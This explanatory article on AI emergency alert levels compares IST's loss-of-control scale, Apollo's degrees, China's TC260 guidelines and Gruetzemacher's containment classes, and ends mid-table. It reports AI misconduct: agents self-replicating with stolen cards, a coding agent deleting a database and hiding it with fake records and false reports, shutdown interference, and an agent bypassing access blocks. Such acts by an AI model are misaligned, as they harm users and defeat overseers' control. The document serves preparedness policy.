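# Tiered AI emergency alert levels linked to preset government actions

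## What is an AI alert level?

An AI alert level is a rating, on a short scale, of how dangerous the current AI situation is. A government chooses in advance which measures go with each step on the scale. Officials may publish the rating or keep it inside government. The idea is based on older systems for terrorism, pandemics and nuclear plant accidents, and is meant to help ministers, agencies, AI companies and sometimes the public know how ready to be.

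Suppose a country has a five-step scale and is at level 2. At nine in the morning, a cloud company tells the government's AI office that copies of an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision) are renting servers with stolen card numbers. By ten, the agent's developer confirms that none of its staff started them. The head of the AI office, whom the plan assigns to make this decision, raises the level to 3. The crisis committee meets at noon. The government asks the developer to suspend the model (temporarily stop people from using it), sends cloud companies a description of the copies so that they can search for them, and tells hospitals and power companies that they should put extra staff on watch. Because the plan already sets out these steps, the committee can spend its first meeting on whatever is unusual about this event.

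### Three ratings that need not agree

The word "level" can mean three things. An alert level rates the current danger. A severity scale rates how bad a particular incident is or was. A response level rates how much protective activity is under way, and a government may set it separately from the alert level.

The United States has a six-level severity scale for cyber attacks, which Matthews described in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. The levels run from white (an unconfirmed or insignificant incident) through orange (one that officials expect to have a measurable effect on security, public safety or the economy) to black. Black means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives, so even this severity scale involves some forecasting.

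The invented event above shows how far the three can drift apart on scales of one to five:

| | First morning | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Alert level | 3: copies are running and nobody knows how many | 2: searches have turned up no copy for three weeks |
| Severity | 1: some fraudulent server bills | 4: investigators learn that the copies altered patient records at two hospitals |
| Response level | 2: one committee and one technical team are at work | 3: several agencies are helping to rebuild the records |

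A government that tied its actions to severity alone would have done almost nothing on the first morning, when acting was easiest. That is a serious defect for AI, where the danger can be high while the severity is still zero. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined two such scenarios in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. In one, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model, the files of numbers that make it up. They argued that a government has few options left once the weights have spread, so most of its preparation should go into prevention. In the other, AI systems speed up AI research until the developer can no longer control the result. They similarly concluded that the best time to step in is before the acceleration starts.

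### The parts of a scheme

The designers of an alert scheme must first decide whether to give one level for the whole national situation or separate levels for cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is very difficult or impossible. A single level is easier to remember, but a hospital wouldn't know from "level 3" alone whether to expect a computer failure or an outbreak.

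Triggers are the observations or judgments that move the level up or down. A trigger can be an observation, such as a cloud company's discovery of unauthorised copies of a model, or a judgment, such as an intelligence agency's belief that a foreign state is about to steal one. Many triggers start out as indicators, which are types of behaviour or event that officials watch because they may precede harm. An indicator becomes a trigger only once the scheme specifies how much of it must be seen, and by whom, to change the level.

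Alert levels are useful only if people do something different at each one. If levels 2 and 3 lead to the same behaviour, they work as a single level.

Each alert level has a set of preset actions, which are measures agreed in advance. In February 2026, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the Australian charity Good Ancestors listed possible actions in The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too*: restricting access to a model, changing the settings under which it runs, pausing an AI service or rolling it back to an earlier version, isolating affected systems, and working with the companies that supply computing power. Each action takes some preparation, and Wasil and colleagues wanted plans to include flowcharts and contact details for the relevant people at AI companies, computing providers and security agencies.

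The last part is the step-down rule, the condition under which officials lower the level. In the invented case, it might be three weeks without a new copy. That rule works because the developer controls the model. If the model were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run its files, the developer could not switch it off everywhere, and a rule that required an end to all copies might keep the country at level 3 permanently.

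### How tightly a level binds

Two governments could use the same levels and the same list of actions and still have very different schemes, because the link between level and action comes in four strengths. Take the request to suspend a model at level 3:

- None: the government announces level 3, and the announcement commits nobody to anything.
- Advisory: the plan recommends that the minister ask the developer to suspend the model, and the minister decides.
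- Default: the request goes out after two hours unless the national security adviser stops it.
- Automatic: the request goes out the moment the level changes, and nobody has the power to hold it back.

The step from an advisory link to a default one matters most, because the action then goes ahead instead of stalling when a minister is unsure, busy or out of reach. Anyone who wants to prevent it has to intervene and take responsibility for that decision. A scheme can also use links of different strengths within one level. Calling a meeting causes little disruption, so it could be automatic. Suspending a model that hospitals and banks rely on could itself do harm, which is a reason to let a named person stop it.

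### Why company risk tiers are different

AI companies already have schemes that resemble an alert scale. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes these schemes, drawing on a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A risk tier is a category of expected harm. A developer tests a system, places it in a tier, and applies the safeguards it has fixed in advance for that tier. The tiers might run from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", and a developer that cannot bring a system down to an acceptable tier should not release it. *Risk Tiers* noted in mid-2025 that who sets the boundaries between tiers is a political question, and that in the absence of regulation governments were leaving the decision to the companies.

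An alert level grades a national situation and prompts the state to act, unlike a tier, which grades one system and binds its developer. The theft scenario of Wasil and colleagues illustrates the difference. A US developer has built a very capable model and plans to pause further work until it has adequate safeguards. Intelligence agencies then pick up signs that foreign actors know about the model and may be planning to steal it. The model's capabilities haven't changed, so a tier based on them stays the same, and the developer is behaving carefully, but the danger to the country has jumped. Some of the remedies that Wasil and colleagues list, such as diplomacy with the suspected attacker or disruption of its hacking operations, are the responsibility of governments.

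The line between tiers and alert levels is not perfectly clear. Caputo and colleagues recommend that developers and regulators reassess a released system when the world around it changes, for instance when a skilled malicious group appears or somebody finds a new way past the system's safeguards. A system's tier can therefore rise even if the system itself stays the same, but the response is still to add safeguards to that system. The memo also describes a gap that tiers leave: each company manages its own risk, while society bears the combined risk from all of them, which is hard to work out. An alert level is meant to express that combined risk, but it doesn't make the risk easier to calculate.

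Having a government write a tier doesn't make it an alert level either. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would have federal agencies, rather than companies, set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as is done with hazard categories for nuclear facilities and biosafety levels for laboratories. These levels would still rate models.

### The case for levels

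Time is the first consideration. The British government warned in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are built to handle. In the runaway-research scenario, Wasil and colleagues would have the government use the first 48 hours to halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights, and bring together experts in AI and national security. Each job needs somebody with the authority to order or request it and a contact at the company who will answer. A government that starts looking for these people only after it learns of the emergency may well take the full 48 hours to find them.

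Alert levels also help people with different specialisms communicate. Wasil and colleagues describe a staffer who receives a worrying report about an AI system and does not know whom to tell. If the staffer does reach a senior official, that official may not see why an AI that is good at AI research is a threat, and may dismiss the concern. If the staffer can say "We have met the conditions for level 4", the official only needs to know what actions level 4 requires, and can leave the reasons to the specialists who wrote the triggers.

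Existing emergency terms do not meet this need. Australia's framework defines cyber incidents as events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. Grundy and Sadler observed that none of the three is affected when an AI system coaches somebody through making a biological weapon. Handling that event as a cyber incident would bring in the wrong people with the wrong plan.

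Alert levels also give people something to practise, because a move from level 2 to level 3 can serve as the script for an exercise. Drills let staff find problems such as a disconnected phone number or a missing legal power before an emergency. Grundy and Sadler argue similarly that AI developers, data centre operators and safety researchers should meet Australia's emergency managers before a crisis, since most have never dealt with them.

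The last part of the case concerns authority, which a real event illustrates. On 18 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent assigned to research government spending on skin medicines got around access blocks on an Australian Medicare statistics service and read non-public files. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the government on 10 September through a public mailbox. Services Australia, the agency that runs the service, passed the message to the national cyber security centre on 15 September. An alert scheme would not have shortened the first 84 days, because nobody had reported the event to the government. It could shorten delays like the next five days by settling beforehand who receives such a message, who judges it and who may act on it. The harm appears to have been small, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said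 the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information, but a five-day delay would matter far more if an agent were still copying itself.

A government can have contact lists, drills and clear authority without numbered alert levels. Levels let officials start many preparations with a single decision, and they provide a middle ground between ignoring a warning and declaring an emergency. How much this helps depends on whether officials change the level when they should, and governments' record of doing so with terrorism alerts and pandemic phases is mixed.

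### From preparedness plans to AI levels

A 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues is an early statement of the idea. They drew on scenario analysis, a planning method that tests institutions against plausible stories, and wrote three scenarios: loss of control, stolen model weights, and a publicly released model that helps people make biological weapons. For each, they asked whether the US government could detect the threat, pass the news upward and respond in time, and they found gaps at all three stages. Their ten recommendations included a staffed hotline, a dedicated emergency unit, regular drills, and written plans with "red-lines" or "triggers" to determine when each plan takes effect. The paper therefore includes triggers and preset actions, but no graded levels between normal business and emergency and no rule for standing down.

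*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) added a reporting deadline. AI providers would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency could coordinate containment. In February 2026, Grundy and Sadler called for an Australian AI crisis plan. They wanted agreement beforehand on how decisions would be made and who could authorise what, and an understanding of what else would break if the government constrained an AI system that essential services use. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has proposed a scale for AI as well.

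China is the only government that has published AI levels tied to a response. In February 2026, Grundy and Sadler described it as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. They said its guidelines set out severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response.

Other governments have since focused on reporting and coordination. The United States has no federal plan for what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, according to The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. However, California and New York now require companies to report AI incidents. In October 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a channel for the United States and China to notify each other if something went wrong with AI. The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026) called this an alert system. Britain announced the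 same month that its cyber security and AI security agencies were studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, but it announced no alert levels.

Australia has gone further than either in reviewing its arrangements. After the Medicare breach, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* (2026) for a rapid review covered reporting thresholds, roles and escalation pathways, but did not mention alert levels. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November. It also announced an AI safety regulator and standards that would require developers to report misaligned behaviour quickly, according to the Associated Press story *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (ABC News, 2026). One recommendation gives the agencies that hold Australia's national crisis plans until the end of 2026 to report how AI could affect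 the hazards in those plans and what they would change.

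## What evidence would raise the level?

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published a warning scale for loss of control of AI that lists what someone would have to observe for each level. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (*AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026) adapted it from "indications and warning", a method US intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War. The analysts wrote down what an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving troops or building up equipment, and watched for it. To do the same for AI, the IST team held four closed meetings with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts, interviewed engineers and ran two crisis exercises.

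The method defines an indicator as a behaviour to watch for, such as resistance to shutdown, and an indication as a documented case of that behaviour in a laboratory or in real use. For example, Palisade Research found that an OpenAI model interfered with its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, which counts as an indication. Only indications change the level. A new theory about how AI might misbehave just gives analysts something more to watch for.

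IST proposes seven indicators:

- Scheming: a system covertly pursues a goal that its operators did not intend, while appearing to cooperate.
- Manipulation: it exploits vulnerable users or weak supervision, or works on people and other AI systems to gain access.
- Deception: it creates false beliefs by misstating or leaving out important facts.
- Self-preservation: it avoids shutdown, correction or replacement.
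- Unauthorised resource acquisition: it obtains computing power, permissions, data or human help beyond its authorised limits.
- Goal misgeneralisation: it competently pursues the wrong goal, which nobody noticed in training because the right goal would have led to the same behaviour there.
- Model and behaviour drift: its safe behaviour gradually erodes in use.

The levels depend on where the indications appear, how many occur together and how much harm follows. "Production" means real use, not testing.

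| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, white (baseline) | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, green (low) | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, yellow (medium) | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator; and/or behaviours that appear in production only sporadically |
| 3, orange (high) | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators together in the same system or context; and/or indicators that grow more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
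| 4, red (severe) | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, black (emergency) | Control and containment have broken down, corrections fail and harm is occurring at scale; and/or a system has successfully pursued the wrong goals on its own, with effects cascading through connected systems or essential infrastructure |

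The counting rules at Levels 3 and 4 rest on a reasonable idea. One odd behaviour may be a bug, but a system that hides a mistake and also resists correction is harder to explain away. (The web summary of the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* leaves out the two-indicator rule, so officials who read only the summary would apply a different test for Level 3.)

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma gave another way to distinguish Level 4 from Level 3, based on whether people can still reverse what is happening. They can at Level 3, but may be losing that ability at Level 4. The number of indicators is a poor guide to this. An agent could show three indicators in an afternoon and be back under control by evening, while another could show only unauthorised resource acquisition and already be running on thousands of machines that nobody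 can find.

### The cyber scale behind the colours

IST's scale uses the same colour at each level as the US Cyber Incident Severity Schema, the six-level scale for cyber attacks described earlier. The top three levels also have the same names (High, Severe and Emergency), as the *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* show. The guidelines come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American organisations defend their computer systems.

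The schema comes from PPD-41, a 2016 presidential directive on how federal agencies respond to major cyber incidents. Its lower levels differ mainly in how likely an incident is to have an effect. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, a green incident is unlikely to affect public health or national security, and a yellow one may. A red incident, one level above orange, will probably have a significant effect.

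Officials use the schema to decide how much coordination an incident needs. In the draft update of CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025), joint activity starts at Level 2. Incidents at Level 3 or above count as "significant" and may lead the government to set up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which runs the federal response. A standing group of agencies decides the severity by consensus, and the National Security Council settles disagreements. CISA calls the schema a qualitative baseline for discussion, not a tool for quantitative risk analysis.

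The schema was for internal use, not for alerting the public, as a former government official stressed in a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations. The official explained that agencies wanted a shared number to help both agency heads, who can panic at a breaking headline, and specialists, who see cyber incidents every day and may react too slowly.

The schema's future is uncertain. CISA released the draft update to the 2016 plan in December 2024 and took comments until February 2025. In late 2026, Matthews still described the update as a draft and the 2016 plan as the existing framework. PYMNTS reported that the Trump administration planned to review PPD-41 and might revise it.

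IST borrowed the American schema's colours but not the procedures that go with them. The American schema rates one incident at a time, and each incident ends. A related power, the Homeland Security Secretary's declaration of a significant incident, lapses after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it. The IST scale rates the whole world, where evidence accumulates. It has no expiry date and no named body to decide the level.

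### Trying the scale on a real case

In 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, although its operator had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the loss, and wrongly told its operator that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the event as isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2. But they also label it with three indicators (deception, self-preservation and scheming), and three indicators in a single case is a criterion for Level 4. The case also meets the Level 4 criteria of strategic concealment and measurable harm.

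The correct level depends on how the reader interprets the punctuation in the Level 4 criteria. Semicolons separate the first four criteria, and "and/or" joins them to the last. If any one criterion is enough, the world reached Level 4, one step below the top, in 2025 because of a single deleted database. If the first four must all be met, Level 4 can't be declared until incidents are widespread, and the three-indicator rule has little effect. A minister would want to know which reading applies before agreeing to suspend anything at Level 4.

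The two-indicator rule has a similar fault. It covers indicators in "the same system or context" but does not require the system to be in real use. A laboratory experiment that produces two indicators at once therefore meets a criterion for Level 3, even though indications that occur only in laboratories belong at Level 1.

Level 0 requires that researchers have observed no indications at all. Past findings can't be undone, so the world couldn't return to Level 0 even if every developer fixed its models tomorrow. Level 1 is also out of reach, since Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have already appeared across experiments, academic research and real deployments. By the scale's own terms, the world can't be below Level 2 now or in the future.

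A time limit would fix this. If analysts counted only indications from the past 90 days, in models that people still use, the lower levels would be reachable again and the scale would have the step-down rule it lacks. Analysts would also need to allow for the amount of AI in use, since ten incidents among a thousand agents are more worrying than twenty among a million. They would need to allow for changes in reporting too, because new reporting laws could double the number of known incidents without any change in the systems.

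Some of IST's evidence also fits the indicators only if they are read very broadly. As an example of goal misgeneralisation, IST cites an analysis of more than 7,700 AI-written files that found security flaws in about 12% of the code. Flawed code is a problem for whoever runs it, but it gives a government little evidence about whether people can still switch AI off. If such flaws count as incidents, they easily meet the Level 3 test of a consistent pattern across deployments, so ordinary bad software would raise the alert level.

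The top levels could produce the opposite error, raising the alert too late. Levels 1 to 3 describe behaviour, while Level 4 adds harm and both routes to Level 5 require damage or cascading effects. A system that had escaped its developer, copied itself to several countries and then shown no further activity might be impossible to recall without having hurt anyone. It would stay at Level 4 until it did something destructive, although the government would most need to act before then.

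IST's scale attaches no government action to any level. IST wants governments and companies to agree on response protocols before the danger reaches a critical point, and it promises later publications on ways to reduce the risk. It takes no formal position on the world's current level, saying that is beyond the scope of its research. Without one worked rating, two governments that adopted the scale could not check whether they were reading it the same way.

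The paper acknowledges three limits. Future systems may escape control in ways nobody has foreseen, so no indicator on the list would catch them. Dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4. And AI systems act faster than people can respond, which may leave too little time to contain a problem after detecting it. If the paper is right about timing and speed, a government that saves its strongest measures for Levels 4 and 5 will probably use them too late. Measures to contain a model would have to start at Level 3 or below, where the evidence is weaker.

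### Ranking by outcome

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, classified loss of control by how badly it turns out. They first compared definitions and found that the leading ones disagree. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under the definition in the International AI Safety Report, a review by scientists from many countries, AI systems must operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The deleted database might count under a broad reading of the European wording, but not under the report's definition, because people regained control easily.

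The Apollo team then reviewed 130 works on the effects of future AI. They found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic cost. They placed the 12 on a graph with two axes: severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing). From the graph they derived three degrees:

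- Deviation: an event causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control: an event causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- Strict loss of control: the harm is total and permanent, as in human extinction. The other four scenarios fall here.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion. A US government risk assessment from 2011 treated a cyber attack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, and the team adjusted that figure for inflation. They turned dollars into a score from 0 to 100 with a logarithmic formula:

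score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A loss of $1.4 billion scores 62, and a loss of $550 trillion, roughly the figure used for extinction, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds about seven points.

The graph's two axes, severity and persistence, in effect show the same number. The scenarios seldom say how long the harm would last, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both. As a result, the graph cannot separate a disaster that is over in an hour from a slow one that nobody can stop. An alert scheme needs that distinction because only the slow one leaves time to act. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic cost is an imperfect measure and that their boundaries are not exact. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, draws a line based on recovery alone, between cases where regaining control is extremely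 costly and cases where it is impossible.

Apollo's team gives the database deletion as an example of deviation, its lowest degree, but the deletion meets several criteria for red on IST's scale. The team set a high threshold on purpose. If officials call every misbehaving agent a loss of control, people may stop believing the warnings. But the rogue agents in the invented example would also have counted as only a deviation on the first morning, when they had done little damage. The team concedes that people may lose control gradually, before any damage shows, and that some deviations may be early signs of something worse. Its degrees therefore work better as a severity scale than as triggers for an alert.

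### Behaviour, capability or harm

An alert level can rise because of what AI systems can do, what they have done, or what damage has followed. Suppose a developer finds in March that its new model can copy itself to rented servers when testers tell it to. In June, a customer's agent running on that model tries to do this without instruction, and the cloud company blocks it. In September, some copies get through and knock out a hospital's booking system. A capability trigger would raise the level in March, a behaviour trigger in June, and a harm trigger in September.

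The capability trigger gives six months' warning, and if the March test comes before release, the developer can hold the model back. But a model's ability to do something is weak evidence that it will. Other developers' models will probably gain the same ability, and abilities rarely go away, so a level based on capability alone tends to rise and stay up. There is also no agreed threshold. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, what smaller skills make them up, or how much of each would be dangerous. They therefore advise governments to work on what they can limit now, such as an AI system's tools and permissions and where people use it.

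Behaviour is better evidence, since the June agent did something unrequested three months before anyone came to harm. It also produces more false alarms, because most odd behaviour leads to no harm. Concealment is a deeper problem for IST's approach, because skilful deception goes undetected and is never counted. A fall in reported cases could mean that models have become more honest or better at hiding their deception. Indicators that leave traces outside the model therefore make better triggers. IST notes that unauthorised resource acquisition can show up as unexpected network connections or unusual requests for permissions. A cloud company could check for these without working out what the model was trying to achieve.

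Harm is the easiest evidence to defend in public, though investigators may still need time to establish that AI caused it. By then it is too late to prevent the harm. A harm trigger is useless for strict loss of control, because nobody would be left to raise the level.

These trade-offs suggest using different evidence at different levels. A new capability could justify low-level steps such as updating contact lists and running a drill, which waste little effort if the danger never appears. Unauthorised behaviour in real use could justify asking a developer to suspend a particular model. Waiting for harm makes sense only for measures too disruptive for a government to defend on weaker evidence. Even then there are exceptions, such as the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model, which the criteria in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*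 would escalate before anyone confirms harm.

Any of these triggers needs agreed measurements, which were missing when the research organisation RAND examined the problem in July 2025. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no common framework for analysing the risk, no consensus on the best warning signs, and no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response. Detection depended on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Detection was even harder for open-source models, because people can modify them with nobody watching. Somani and colleagues recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and shared criteria for detecting it.

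IST's scale, published seven months later, gives a definition and a list of things to watch for. It does not specify how many cases are needed, over what period, or who must confirm them. A trigger that included those details might read: "Raise the level to 3 if two cloud companies confirm, within 30 days of each other, that AI agents have obtained servers without authorisation, and the head of the AI office accepts their reports."

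## Which schemes attach government actions to AI alert levels?

China's guidelines for AI emergencies come closest to setting out actions for each alert level, which the IST scale does not do, but companies are responsible for most of those actions. An academic proposal by Gruetzemacher has the fullest list of measures for governments.

### AI in China's emergency system

In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new National Emergency Response Plan. It lists "artificial intelligence security" among areas for "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI disasters as large as major natural ones.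 Other events from the same months support this reading. On 28 February the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session that put AI risks under "public security", alongside disaster prevention, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI. In April, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI risks.

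Listing a field marks it for officials to watch but doesn't specify what they should do about it. Zhang and colleagues describe China's mechanisms for AI emergency preparedness as underdeveloped.

The procedure comes from China's Emergency Response Law, which divides the handling of an emergency into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of trouble and issue warnings, then contain the harm and rescue people, and finally rebuild. They have used this sequence for natural disasters, severe accidents and disease outbreaks. The phases are separate from levels, which rate the danger or the damage, so a small data leak and a national disaster can both go through all four phases.

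In September 2025 TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, adapted the sequence for companies that offer generative AI services, such as chatbots. LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) lists the adapted phases as preparation, monitoring and early warning, handling, and review and improvement. The last phase replaces the law's reconstruction phase with learning from the incident.

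### A severity scale that companies apply to themselves

TC260's guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including harmful content, data leaks and cyber attacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The categories come from an existing national standard. Severity depends on the importance of the affected services and data, the size of the business losses, and the harm to society.

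There are four levels, and the numbers run the opposite way from IST's, with Level 1 the gravest. AI Safety in China gives examples for the top two:

- Level 1 (especially major): large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.
- Level 2 (major): a mass leak of sensitive personal data.
- Level 3 (significant).
- Level 4 (general).

The examples leave much to judgment. A leak of 50,000 medical records could be Level 2 or Level 3, depending on what counts as "mass".

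The company is responsible for most of the work. Before an incident, it should set up a response team, train staff, run drills, and write measures for each category and level of incident. While the service is running, it should monitor the model's inputs and outputs and the system's traffic, with automatic alerts. During an incident, it should rate the severity, activate the matching plan, contain the problem (for example, by suspending the service or retraining the model), and notify regulators. Afterwards, it should audit what happened and update its plans.

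In the December 2024 draft, the company's own response team evaluates the incident and activates the plan, so the company makes the first judgment about severity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. Companies should immediately report incidents rated from Level 1, the most serious, to Level 3, and handle less serious ones through routine reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. Because the rating affects how quickly the government finds out, a company that wants to avoid immediate contact from its regulator has a reason to choose Level 4.

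Even an honest company could report too late. In the hypothetical case of AI agents that rent servers with stolen card numbers, all three factors are low on the first morning, so the developer would probably rate the incident Level 4 and report it in the routine way. A month later, when investigators find altered patient records, the same incident might be Level 2.

The guidelines have two further gaps. First, they are for providers of AI services, so they may not cover incidents with unreleased models, although runaway AI research and the theft of a new model's weights could both happen before release. Second, they barely cover the most serious dangers. AI Safety in China found brief references to AI-driven cyber attacks and nothing on loss of control, possibly because some Chinese experts do not consider loss of control urgent. A later issue of AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated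 think tank ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

Official concern has grown since then. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that warnings from researchers at the US developer Anthropic had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published the same month, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. Its preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people might not be able to predict and control how fast or in what direction it develops.

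The framework also has an appendix on grading AI risks, but its grades are closer to a company's risk tiers than to alert levels. The 2025 edition had five grades, from low to extremely serious, based on where and how widely people use an AI system and how intelligent it is, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

### What is binding, and what the state must do

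China's main binding rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures of August 2023. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers matters such as discrimination, reliability and "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues say that current regulations also require companies to report incidents.

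Neither the emergency guidelines nor the governance framework is binding, although TC260 wrote the guidelines to help implement the Interim Measures. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, nevertheless sees the framework as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps regulations, because the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, guided the work. China's basic security standard for generative AI is officially "recommended", yet Zhang and colleagues describe its document checks and its tests for 31 risks as steps that providers must pass before they offer a model to the public. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 added an article on AI risk monitoring but created no new duties for developers.

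The state's duties are much less developed than the companies'. The guidelines include measures for government agencies, but regulators mainly receive companies' reports. A plan for data security incidents from China's industry ministry (MIIT), *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, shows what a fuller version might look like. It uses the same four severity names as TC260's draft but puts MIIT's cyber security leadership group in command of the response, under a national coordination body. Companies that process data remain chiefly responsible for protecting it. An AI plan on this model would specify whom in government a company should call and which officials were in charge.

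The Chinese state has acted against a risky AI system without such a plan. In early 2026, Chinese technology companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand its user and delete emails or essential business data. Central regulators restricted the agent's use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor it for abnormal behaviour and shut it down if they found any. Zhang and colleagues do not describe a severity level behind any of these steps. The case suggests that a government can act quickly without levels when the measures are mild and it controls the organisations involved, but ordering a private developer to shut down a popular service would be harder.

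### Could company policies supply the early phases?

Zhang and colleagues argue that China could fill the gap in its first two phases with frontier safety policies, in which developers set out risk tiers for dangerous capabilities. They compare these policies to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, and contrast them with fire escapes, which only limit losses after a fire starts.

China already requires developers to register their models before release. Zhang and colleagues would make registration depend on having a safety policy and passing tests for catastrophic risks. The policy would have to name several capability thresholds that the current model has not reached and the safeguards for each. Zhang and colleagues argue that prevention and early warning have to be in place before an emergency, and that a safety policy contributes to both. It helps with prevention because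 the developer must decide what it will do about, say, a model that can help make biological weapons before it has one. The developer must also keep testing for that capability, which provides early warning, much as seismologists monitor for earthquakes.

Google DeepMind has promised to share information with governments when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels, which could connect a company's tiers to a national alert level. A government could respond to such a notice with modest preset actions, such as calling in specialists or checking that cloud companies can search for unauthorised copies of the model. The notice would arrive before any harm, which isn't possible under TC260's severity levels.

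Companies' record of keeping these promises is mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold. But in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. Twenty companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety policies. Eight had not done so by December 2025, including all three Chinese signatories.

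Zhang and colleagues see this record as a reason to write the policies into law. A law would make it harder for a company to ignore its policy but might not stop the company from weakening it. They leave open whether developers or the state should set the thresholds, and a developer that sets its own thresholds can change them. They also acknowledge that the policies work best for dangers that can be foreseen and tested for.

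The policies do less for the response and recovery phases. For these, Zhang and colleagues suggest suspending or restricting dangerous models, having computing providers cut off hardware, calling on outside experts who are already vetted, and investigating failures without assigning blame. They don't specify how serious an incident must be before each step, or who may order it.

### Gruetzemacher's three classes

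Gruetzemacher begins where the company policies stop, with an AI system that is already outside human control. The framework, published in May 2026, concentrates on the infrastructure that such a system needs to keep running: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies. Containment means cutting off some of these. There are three classes:

- Class 0: the incident does not merit significant restrictions on essential infrastructure. Measures affect at most a single facility, such as one data centre.
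- Class 1: the incident merits significant restrictions, such as shutting down part of a cloud network or disconnecting some communications.
- Class 2: the incident merits a widespread emergency shutdown of essential infrastructure.

The measures also depend on whether the loss of control is adversarial, meaning that an AI system intentionally undermines human control, or accidental, meaning that no person or AI system intends it. For example, an accidental loss of control might occur when many AI systems react to each other so fast that they use up energy or money before people can step in.

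| Class | Accidental: automatic cut-offs | Adversarial: authorised escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, points at which a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI systems as a countermeasure |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks into separate parts, emergency controls on computing power | Division or shutdown of networks, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
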